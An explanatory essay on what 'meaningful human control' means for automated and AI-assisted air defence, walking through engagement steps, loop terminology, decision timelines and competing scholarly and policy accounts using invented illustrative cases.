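# Meaningful human control over lethal decisions in AI-assisted air defence

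## How does an air defence engagement work, and where can a person decide?

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones and stopping them before they do harm. A ground battery or a warship does this with radars, computers that turn radar returns into a picture of the sky, and guns or guided missiles. Crews often have only minutes, and sometimes seconds, to respond, so engineers began to automate the work early. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic system, the Mark 56, to the Second World War. The survey found at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. It also found that automation in these systems serves only to detect, track, rank and possibly attack incoming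 threats faster and more accurately than a person could.

Since 2013, diplomats and campaigners have argued about "meaningful human control", the standard that people, not only machines, must understand, direct and answer for the use of force. They disagree about exactly what the standard requires, and air defence systems are hard to fit into the debate. A newer question is what language models, AI systems that produce summaries and answers in words, would add to a crew's understanding of what is in the sky, or take away from it. Both questions depend on what happens between the first radar return and the explosion, and on when a person can still change the outcome.

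### Why a defensive shot can be a lethal decision

Many air defence targets, such as rockets, have nobody aboard, so shooting them down seems less troubling than most uses of force. Other targets carry people, and a radar return does not show who is inside. At long range, an airliner and a bomber both appear as moving points with a height, a speed and perhaps a transponder code. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

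The other danger is debris, because an interception over a town drops wreckage from the target and fragments of the interceptor on the people below. An interceptor that misses also falls to the ground. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the risks of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target are higher on land than at sea. They think this is the main reason the land version of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun used as a last line of defence, engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at fast attack boats.

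The person deciding whether to fire has no safe default. Holding fire can also kill people, because a missile that gets through may hit a barracks or a hospital.

### From a radar return to an identity

The U.S. Army field manual *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2020) divides an engagement into successive steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Other services use different terms for much the same steps.

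Surveillance and detection are almost entirely automated. The radar scans its assigned airspace, and software picks out returns that stand out from the background. People decide beforehand, sometimes days earlier, where to put the radar, which way to point it and when to let it transmit, since transmitting gives away its position. The radar of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, covers a sector rather than the full circle, so the choice of sector also determines which directions it can't see.

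The software then links successive detections into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and course. Nobody does this by hand at modern speeds, but an operator can compare a track with reports from other sensors and notice errors, such as two aircraft flying close together that have merged into one symbol. Such errors carry over into every later step.

The next step is classification, which the Army treats as separate from identification. Classifying a track means determining what kind of object it is, such as a cruise missile or a helicopter. A related task, discrimination, separates real targets from decoys. Identification means judging whether the track is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A ballistic missile's trajectory is unlike that of anything else, and the Army generally treats the missile as hostile on that basis, so classifying it nearly settles its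 identification. Aircraft need to be identified separately, because both sides may fly the same type.

The best-known tool for identifying aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator sends a coded radio query, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft sends back a valid coded reply. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that IFF can positively identify only friends. An object that sends no valid reply may be an enemy, an airliner (which carries no military codes), or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an outdated key. NATO has made Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, its standard for aircraft entering a theatre of operations. This should reduce failures to identify friendly aircraft, but it does not help identify airliners. Close-in guns such as Phalanx usually have no IFF.

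Crews therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Positive identification relies on observed characteristics, such as a visual sighting, electronic emissions or an IFF reply. Procedural identification relies on agreed rules about where, how high and when friendly aircraft fly. A commander also publishes hostile criteria, the conditions under which a crew may call a track hostile. The Army's examples include an aircraft that begins an attack, one that merely appears to be in an attack posture, and one that fails to give a proper friendly code.

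People decide how certain an identification must be before a weapon is fired. In an edition of their air defence doctrine that predates the 2023 revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh confidence in an identification against the risk of getting it wrong. Against many simultaneous attackers, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to reduce the chance that an attacker gets through. That decision affects every shot in the raid, even though the commander may never see a radar screen.

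### From an identity to a shot

Threat evaluation predicts what the object will hit, and when. Much of this is simple calculation from the object's track. The Phalanx software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land to determine whether it is worth an interceptor. Weapon assignment then pairs the target with a launcher and, if the missile needs guidance in flight, with a radar. An operator can reorder the queue of targets, but in a dense raid few will be able to state a reason for disagreeing with it in time.

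Permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may use their weapons. One part of them, the weapons control status, changes what the same track means to a crew:

- Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

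Under the last of these, a missing IFF reply is enough to permit firing. Under "weapons tight", a missing reply can still count as evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the hostile criteria include it. In each case, a person made a decision about a class of objects before the particular object appeared.

The person with authority over an engagement is often not the one at the console. In US practice an area air defence commander, usually an air force officer, sets the rules for the whole theatre, and the highest headquarters able to manage the fight normally keeps the authority to identify targets. For aircraft, Patriot crews typically wait for an engagement order sent down by voice or data link. Short-range units cannot wait. The U.S. Army delegates engagements of rockets and small drones to the lowest level, because they would be over before a request had climbed the chain of command,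 and the U.S. Air Force likewise describes authority for point defence, including defence against small drones, as often delegated. (One term in the Army manual invites confusion. "Autonomous operations" there means a crew that has lost contact with its headquarters and decides alone. It has nothing to do with the weapon deciding.)

After launch, a person's ability to stop an engagement depends on the weapon and the order given. "Hold fire" tells crews to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles in the air continue. A third order, "engage hold", exists only for Patriot and THAAD, which defends against ballistic missiles. It blocks automatic engagement of one named target while the rest of the system stays in automatic mode. Its main use is to avoid wasting a second missile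 on a target already under fire, but it also lets a person veto the automatic engagement of a single track.

The last step is to assess whether the shot worked and whether another is needed. If the crew fires one missile and checks the result before deciding whether to fire again, a person makes a second decision with better information. Firing two missiles nearly together, which the Army allows when time is short, removes that second decision.

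### Operating modes and the loop

The usual terms classify weapons by what happens when the person does nothing. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon cannot fire until the person approves the engagement. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon can fire by itself, but the person watches and can stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets, and nobody can intervene in time.

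Operators can switch most large systems between manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. In manual mode, a person chooses the target and orders the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the software does most of the preparation and a person approves the launch. In automatic mode, the software can complete the engagement within limits that people set beforehand. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Patriot and the US Navy's shipboard Aegis system have an automatic mode for raids so large that they would overwhelm human operators, and that both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, defends such weapons as effective and safe in combat. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the fully automatic mode of Aegis is for self-defence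 against anti-ship cruise missiles. They assume that close-in guns normally run with a person on the loop, because these guns are the last line of defence, but they concede that there is little public information on the rules for each system.

A single label for a whole weapon, such as "human in the loop", hides which steps are automated. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual on Patriot describes separate modes for identification, which could be automatic or manual, and engagement, which could be automatic or semi-automatic. A crew could therefore run identification automatically and engagement semi-automatically. By the usual definition a person is then in the loop, because the system cannot fire without the operator's approval. But the operator is approving a shot at an object that software has already identified as hostile, and the approval adds little unless there is time to check that identification.

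Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw the line between *in* and *on* the loop elsewhere, for roughly this reason. They studied 28 air defence systems and used a five-level scale that runs from people deliberating over each target to programs attacking without human involvement. When a program picks the target and a person must approve it, they place the person *on* the loop, while in SIPRI's survey the person would be *in* it. They argue that at machine speed, required approval becomes a time-limited veto. This is a fair description of some engagements, but as a definition it gives the same name to weapons that need a person's approval to fire and weapons that fire unless a person stops them. Bode and Watts themselves revert to the common usage when they describe the firing stage, where the operator in the loop "must approve weapons release". The common usage is clearer,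 provided "in the loop" is not taken to mean that the person had time to think.

### How much time is left for judgement

How much time there is depends first on geometry. A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. From a height h, the distance to the horizon is about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere, and engineers allow for this by using a radius one third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12√h. The antenna and the missile each have their own distance to the horizon, and the two add up:

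radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

If a radar antenna is 20 m above the water and a missile is flying at 5 m, the radar can first detect the missile at a range of 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later.

The crew has only part of the 92 seconds to decide. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to form and classify a track, passing the order and launching take 5 more, the interceptor averages 600 m/s, and it must meet the missile at least 3 km from the ship. These values are illustrative and describe no particular weapon. The missile reaches the 3 km mark after 82 seconds. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so it must leave by second 77. Subtracting the 15 seconds for tracking and launch leaves the crew 62 seconds to decide. The table shows the time left for other plans and missile speeds.

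| Illustrative case | Missile arrives after | First interceptor must leave by | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot, meeting the missile 3 km out | 92 s | 77 s | 62 s |
| Two shots, with 5 s between them to check the result | 92 s | 62 s | 47 s |
| First shot meets the missile 12 km out | 92 s | 32 s | 17 s |
| One shot at 3 km, missile flying at 900 m/s | 31 s | 22 s | 7 s |

In a minute, a commander can query an aircraft by radio, check a flight schedule or ask a superior, but seven seconds leaves little time to do more than press a button. Between these extremes, the time available for identification depends a good deal on the commander's preferences, because intercepting far from the ship or allowing for a second attempt means firing earlier. The system itself can take up little of the time. Boulanin and Verbruggen give 6 seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, then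 Britain's main air defence system, so a crew that feels rushed usually lacks warning time rather than computing speed.

An airborne radar at 3,000 m would give more warning, because it would detect the same missile, flying at 5 m, from about 235 km away, which is 13 minutes at 300 m/s. The launcher can use that time only if it receives the distant radar's track and the crew trusts it, which is one reason the US Army has been building a common network for its radars and launchers. Earlier detection is therefore another way to deal with a short deadline, though automatic fire may be the only option left to a ship whose outside sensors have failed.

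When many targets arrive together, an operator also has less time to judge each one. *Army eyeing fall release of new Air and Missile Defense Strategy* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, named complexity and mass first among the lessons of recent fighting. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 drones approach together and that tracking and interceptor flight leave a total of 160 seconds for judgement. One operator taking the drones in turn has 8 seconds for each. A second operator doubles that, if the two can divide the targets without confusion. The machinery is not limited to one target at a time. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once.

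If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the single operator can check eight tracks, which leaves twelve unexamined. If eleven of those are drones and one is a friendly helicopter, a system with a person in the loop does not fire at any of them, which spares the helicopter's crew but lets the drones through. A system with a person on the loop fires at all twelve and, if every shot hits, stops the drones but kills the crew.

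## What makes human control meaningful?

The single operator facing twenty tracks could also have approved every shot after eight seconds without properly checking any of them. The battery would then have fired at nineteen drones and a friendly helicopter, with a person in the loop throughout. The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude approvals like these. People who use the phrase disagree about whose understanding counts, when that person must apply it, and whether anyone must be able to stop an individual shot.

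Three invented cases make the disagreements easier to see:

- **The three-second approval.** Software labels a track hostile and recommends firing. The operator presses the approval button three seconds later, having looked at nothing except the recommendation.
- **The ship's gun.** A captain checks that no friendly or civilian aircraft are near, then switches a close-in gun to automatic mode. Twenty minutes later the gun destroys an incoming missile. Nobody approved the shot, and it was over too quickly for anyone to stop it.
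- **The late veto.** A battery is in automatic mode on a commander's orders. An operator who knows the system well works out from a flight plan and a radio call that one track is an airliner. She orders the system to hold fire, but the missile is already about to hit.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use. Bode and Watts trace it to the group's April 2013 paper on British policy towards "killer robots". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, starts instead from a briefing paper that Article 36 wrote for a United Nations meeting of experts in 2014. In that paper the group argued that law and military practice already contain an expectation that people control when, where and how they use weapons, and with what effects. It also argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on,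 knowing nothing else, does not control the weapon, an example that is still in use.

The three-second approval is close to this example, except that the operator responds to a recommendation from software that has processed a great deal of radar data, rather than to a light that conveys almost nothing. Whether this difference matters depends on what the operator knows about the software.

Article 36 deliberately left the meaning of "meaningful human control" open to allow for negotiation. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the phrase's success partly to this "constructive ambiguity". The phrase also let diplomats stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask what control people should have over any weapon. Critics reply that the standard is too imprecise to follow. DiNapoli answers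 that law often uses imprecise standards: negligence cases depend on what a "reasonable person" would do, and the law of war requires "feasible precautions" without listing them. This comparison is only partly reassuring for air defence, because courts worked out what "reasonable" means in public, over many cases, whereas armed forces keep the details of most engagements secret.

### What the person must know and be able to do

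Early accounts list conditions on the person who uses the weapon. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, set very demanding ones. A commander must be fully aware of the target area, take an active part in the attack with enough time to deliberate about the target, and be able to abort quickly. None of the three cases meets these conditions.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, asked for less. DiNapoli reproduces their conditions:

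1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

These conditions do not include an ability to intervene after activation. Article 36's own 2016 list and a 2017 list from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both do. Article 36's list also includes predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability. DiNapoli thinks that requiring an ability to intervene is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. A good argument for his view is that a gunner cannot recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say that the gunner had no control over its use.

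A shell falls roughly where the gunner aimed it, but an automatic weapon selects its target after it is activated, from whatever its sensors detect. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat as the core problem that the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The longer the weapon stays on, the less that person's original decision accounts for what it might hit.

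The ship's gun meets Horowitz and Scharre's conditions because the captain made a conscious, informed decision. The three-second approval probably fails them, since the operator knows nothing about the target beyond the recommendation. A defender could reasonably answer that the recommendation is itself good information if tests have shown the software to be right 999 times in 1,000 in these conditions, but that moves control from the operator to whoever tested the software and decided to rely on it. In the late-veto case, control depends on the commander who ordered automatic mode and on whether that commander knew airliners were passing.

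Bode and Watts derive their conditions from accidents with air defence systems, and they apply them to each targeting decision. Operators need:

1. a functional understanding of how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, such as a tendency to misclassify certain tracks;
2. sufficient understanding of the situation;
3. the capacity to scrutinise the system's decision instead of over-trusting it, which includes access to sources other than the system's own output.

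Bode and Watts add that operators should "of course" be able to abort. They want these conditions in international law as hard limits, and they argue that restrictions on the weapon or its surroundings should not outweigh the interaction between operator and machine. The three-second approval therefore fails the conditions even if the operator understands the software perfectly, because she had no other evidence and scrutinised nothing. The ship's gun also fails them, since nobody examined the decision to fire at that missile. In the late veto, the operator meets all three conditions but cannot abort. Bode and Watts mention the power to abort almost in passing, although the lives of the airliner's passengers depend on it.

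To distinguish the two kinds of failure, suppose for illustration that the software recommends firing at 95% of real threats and 5% of the harmless aircraft that come within range.

| What the operator does | Shots at real threats | Shots at harmless aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 95% | 5% |
| Rejects one recommendation in ten at random | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Checks independently: rejects four in five wrong recommendations and one in fifty right ones | 93.1% | 1% |
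| Makes the same checks, but always too late | 95% | 5% |

An operator who approves everything for lack of knowledge, or who always responds too late for lack of time, does not change the software's results. An operator who rejects at random does change them, but only by making the weapon fire less, and without understanding the decisions. Independent checking cuts wrong shots by four fifths but lets a few more real threats through.

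### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people have the control that moral responsibility requires when their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea from a single person to a system of people and machines, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

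*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. A gun that spares a friendly helicopter only because the helicopter is behind a mast is not tracking its crew's reason for sparing friends, because it would have fired if the helicopter had been a little to the left. A gun designed to ignore slow aircraft so that it would spare helicopters does track that reason, at least for slow helicopters.

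*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Blaming a junior operator who never understood the software does not satisfy this condition.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button or be present when the weapon fires, so the operator's three-second approval is almost irrelevant. Both conditions could hold without her if the software separates threats from airliners on the right grounds and a commander who understood its limits chose to rely on it. If either the software or the commander falls short of this, her approval does not make up for it.

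The ship's gun satisfies tracing through the captain, but it satisfies tracking only within limits. If a friendly jet flew fast and straight at the ship, a gun with no means of recognising friends would fire at it. The captain's check makes this unlikely, but it does not make the gun respond differently to a jet and a missile. Reasonable people could disagree about how many such possibilities a system must handle.

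The late veto fails the tracking condition because the operator knew the best possible reason not to fire and the system did not respond to it. The tracing condition may still be met, because the outcome may lead back to a commander who understood and accepted the risk of automatic mode. Someone can therefore be answerable for a shot that was not under meaningful human control.

### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

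Tracking and tracing give a crew little idea of what to do on a given afternoon. The SIPRI and ICRC study is more practical. Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control that people can combine:

- controls on the weapon, such as which types of target it may attack, over what area and for how long, and how it deactivates if something goes wrong;
- controls on the environment, such as exclusion zones, warnings, or using the weapon only where there are no civilians;
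- controls through human-machine interaction, such as supervising the weapon and stepping in when necessary.

Where one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger. Together they must give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that environment and leave the use of force in a specific attack to the user's judgement and intent.

Boulanin and colleagues use missile defence as their example of a task too fast for people to supervise well, and they propose tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to compensate. For weapons aimed at objects rather than people, they accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances. The ship's gun can meet these terms, provided that the captain has kept other aircraft away. In the three-second approval, they would not count the operator's press as control. If approval amounts to rubber-stamping,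 they write, the weapon is effectively an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled, and it needs the same strict limits on target and environment as an autonomous weapon. In the late veto, the operator had the awareness that supervision requires but not the time, and control of the surroundings had also failed because an airliner was within range.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level of control for every weapon, but they are more suspicious of exceptions. They use the main ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons to identify three roles that people must keep. As "fail-safe actor", a person guards against breaches of the rules that protect civilians. As "accountability attractor", a person can be held responsible. As "moral agency enactor", a person keeps the decision in the hands of a moral agent, out of respect for human dignity. The operator with three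 seconds to decide cannot catch an error, and it is hard to see what moral decision she has made. The late veto fails because the person meant to be the safeguard could not act as one.

Because the behaviour of such weapons is uncertain, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of control by default. States could accept less control only for specific weapons and uses, and only if they agreed internationally that people would still fill all three roles. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German air defence gun, as less troubling than other autonomous weapons because both defend against objects. The ship's gun would still need an internationally agreed exception under their rule.

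On this view, the same captain, with the same gun and the same knowledge, would have acceptable control or lack it depending on whether governments had signed a document. That is hard to believe as a description of control. The requirement makes more sense as a safeguard against states that would otherwise grant themselves exceptions.

### Does deploying a weapon amount to controlling it?

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He would redefine the loop as everything people consider in designing and using a weapon, so that no weapon could fall outside human control.

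This view is partly right, because debates about the last few seconds can neglect the earlier decisions that do most to determine who gets hurt. Deveraux cites an American example from the treaty talks, in which a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex resembles artillery fire at the same area. But if every weapon is under human control by definition, we learn nothing about a particular weapon from being told that it is under human control. All three cases meet that definition, including the one in which the missile hits an airliner. A driver who releases the brake of an empty lorry at the top of a hill chose the time and place and is responsible for the crash, but does not control the lorry on its way down.

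Deveraux's practical proposals distinguish adequate from inadequate control better than his redefinition does. He wants training and certification for the people who plan and operate these weapons, clear rules on which commanders may authorise them after proper planning, restrictions on targets, areas and time without human contact, and investigations when something goes wrong. A captain who lacked the training or set no limits would not meet these conditions. (Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles separately, as an accepted necessity and a case of human-machine teaming.) The conditions are sensible, resemble those of Horowitz and Scharre, and do not depend on his claim that people are always in control.

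DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, shares Deveraux's dislike of the loop but wants to replace it with meaningful human control. He has four complaints:

- **Nobody can say where the loop begins and ends.** A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, and on the loop if it covers only speed and distance.
- **The term sets no standard for what the person does.** An operator asleep at the console is as much "in the loop" as an alert one.
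- **It draws attention away from designers.** When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy first blamed the crew. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.
- **It starts from the machine.** People then look for their place around the machine, when the machine ought to be a tool under their command.

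Most of the ambiguity about the loop's boundaries goes away if the loop covers one engagement. The complaint about standards is fair, and the loop is no longer useful as a standard. It is still useful for describing what a weapon does when the operator does nothing.

DiNapoli instead proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He gives the example of a father walking near a road, who has taught his own child to stop but may need to grab a neighbour's child by the hand. A person does not have to recheck everything the machine has processed, just as a conductor does not have to play every instrument.

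DiNapoli applies these ideas to C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. He first shows how little an operator's approval can mean when there is almost no time to give it. Later he argues that people can control the same system meaningfully in fully automatic mode, because the engineers who programmed it built their judgement into it. The two points are compatible, but together they show that his trade-off needs a lower limit on control at the time of use. Otherwise, enough testing could replace all such control, and his position would end up close to Deveraux's. Boulanin and colleagues supply this limit by insisting that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where people can judge the particular attack. The captain who checks the sky before switching on the gun exercises that control, which an engineer who finished work on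 the software five years earlier cannot provide.

He also argues that a supervisor can control a system without controlling each of its actions, much as someone making popcorn cannot control each kernel but can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. By that reasoning, the operator in the late veto still has control of the battery because she can shut it down before it fires again. This is a reasonable way to manage many small errors, but it does not help if the first error is shooting down an airliner.

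### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Three-second approval | Ship's gun | Late veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2016 list) | Fails | Unclear: depends on what counts as timely intervention | Fails |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably fails | Passes | Depends on what the commander knew |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on the software and on who chose to rely on it | Passes within limits | Fails tracking |
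| Boulanin and colleagues | Approval earns no credit; other limits must suffice | Can pass in narrow circumstances | Fails |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Needs an internationally agreed exception | Fails |
| Bode and Watts | Fails | Fails | Fails, only because she cannot abort in time |
| Deveraux | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| DiNapoli | Operator's part fails; design and testing may compensate | Passes | Control of the system, not of the shot |

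The accounts differ most on the ship's gun, and much of the disagreement is about what the captain has to control. The captain had no control over each shot, but may have had a good deal over the defence of the ship for a limited period. Article 36 campaigned for control over "individual attacks", but a gun's defence against a raid could count as one attack or many, so this does not settle the disagreement.

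A better test may be whether the facts that justified switching on the gun still hold when it fires. This can be put in numbers. If the gun reaches R kilometres and other aircraft fly at speed v, then a captain who wants to be sure that none will be within reach during a period T must account for every aircraft out to

R + v × T

An airliner flies at about 250 m/s. Before putting a gun with a reach of 2 km into automatic mode for one minute, the captain needs to know about aircraft up to 17 km away. For twenty minutes, that distance grows to about 302 km. The gun's own limits on speed and direction reduce the danger, as does fresh information from the ship's radar if someone is watching it and can switch the gun off. Without such updates, a decision that was well informed at the start can become a guess while the gun is still on. This is a reason to side with Boulanin and colleagues over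 Bode and Watts on the first minute, but to be much less sure about the twentieth.

Requiring an operator to press a button does little to settle whether human control is meaningful. The press is not sufficient for control, because an operator who approves whatever the software recommends does not change the outcome the software determined. Deveraux would call that case controlled, but on his view the control existed before she pressed the button. The press is also not necessary if Horowitz and Scharre, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Boulanin and colleagues, or DiNapoli are right, since each allows that someone could exercise control earlier.

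## Must a person approve every shot?

A captain who checks the sky and then switches a close-in gun to automatic mode has approved its shots before any missile appears. This is advance authorisation: a person approves, beforehand, engagements that meet set conditions of target type, place and time. The case for it in air defence has four premises:

1. Some attacks come too fast, or in numbers too large, for a person to approve each shot.
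2. The targets are mostly missiles, rockets and drones with nobody aboard.
3. The weapon defends a limited area, and people watch over it.
4. Failing to fire can also kill.

If all four hold, waiting for approval leads to more deaths among the people under attack and saves few lives elsewhere. Each is true of some engagements, but people disagree about how often all four hold together, and how long they continue to hold after a commander gives the authorisation.

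### When approval would come too late

A fast sea-skimming missile can leave a crew about seven seconds for judgement, and in a salvo the crew must split that time among several targets. In Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025), Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues from such timelines that Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, needs command systems that decide without human input. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposes a smaller change, moving people from in the loop to on the loop (Defense One, 2025).

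A supervisor's approval may have no effect if it arrives too late. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulation of drones and ground robots that could start a mission only while they had both a current sighting of a threat and a supervisor's authorisation. In 20 runs at each setting, the mission always started when the supervisor answered within 10 seconds, but never when the answer took 20 seconds. The intruder crossed the camera's field of view in about 8.5 seconds, so the sighting had expired before the slower answer came. The exact limit depends on that geometry, but in every such system, letting sightings stay valid for longer gives the supervisor more time to think and makes the system more likely to act on outdated evidence.

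One objection is that this premise covers only attacks that are too fast for a person to approve each shot. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, distinguish "management by consent", in which software acts only if a person agrees, from "management by exception", in which it acts unless a person objects. Although they work for a defence contractor and are considering hypersonic weapons, they prefer consent unless there is almost no time to respond, because it keeps the operator engaged. On that view, the speed of a hypersonic salvo does not justify automatic fire at a drone that is four minutes away.

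Some critics want to remove the time pressure. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that autonomous systems may have to run at human speed. That is reasonable advice for an attacker, who chooses when to strike, but a defender cannot control the speed of an incoming missile. Defenders can use the ICRC's version in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from taking feasible precautions. If another weapon would leave time for a person to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require using that one.

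*Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate delay would be exempt. So even ARI, which wants a person in the loop by default, accepts that the fastest attacks may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. US policy also exempts some supervised defences from its special review of autonomous weapons.

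The five-second pause is harder to defend. ARI estimates that people need at least about three seconds to form a useful picture of a situation, with worthwhile gains up to about seven. It bases this on research that includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. But ARI argues that at ten seconds or less the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless, because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it. If so, a five-second pause would delay the shot and add little judgement. ARI concedes that the pause is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it.

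### Uncrewed targets and crewed mistakes

Most of the intended targets of air defences have nobody aboard, but the friendly and civilian aircraft that may be shot down by mistake often carry people.

In March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected and survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. If that is right, a pilot fired, and having a person make the decision did not prevent the mistake.

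Work argues that human error is a reason for more automation. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and that people made most of the misidentifications. He expects AI to do better, particularly in air defence and air combat. But the figures don't compare people with machines. People presumably made nearly all the identifications in that war, so they would have made most of the mistakes however accurate they were.

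The law does not draw a simple line between crewed and uncrewed targets. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, but it counts fighter jets among the objects that are military by nature. An enemy jet is therefore a permissible kind of target under its proposal, even with a pilot aboard. Whether a target is crewed matters more for the consequences of an error, because shooting down a friendly helicopter kills its crew, while shooting down a friendly drone only wastes equipment.

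### How limited is the area, and who is watching?

The air traffic around a battery changes even when the battery stays in one place. Near a city, military flights, airliners, air ambulances and private drones may all be in the air during an attack. A commander can close the airspace, but flights already in it need time to leave, and a pilot with a broken radio may never hear the order.

Conditions also change after the commander gives the authorisation. Suppose six harmless aircraft an hour come within reach of a battery in automatic mode, and its software would wrongly fire at 5% of them. That makes 0.3 wrong shots an hour on average. If the aircraft arrive independently, the chance of at least one wrong shot in t hours is

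1 − e^(−0.3t)

This risk is 0.5% over one minute, about 9.5% over twenty minutes and 97% over twelve hours. Although the weapon and its software stay the same, a commander who was right to accept the risk for a minute could be badly wrong to accept it overnight.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from the law. It treats each engagement of an object as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. When activating the weapon, the user must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a weapon left on indefinitely over a busy region, so the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and duration.

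Supervision is supposed to catch what the authorisation did not foresee, but whether it can depends on how many engagements each person watches. Work describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks its own vehicle to attack within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each attack would take 40 operators, which he considers absurd. The example is a good argument against such a requirement, but it also counts against the idea that people are supervising the attacks, because one supervisor could not stop the wrong one if approving them takes 40 people.

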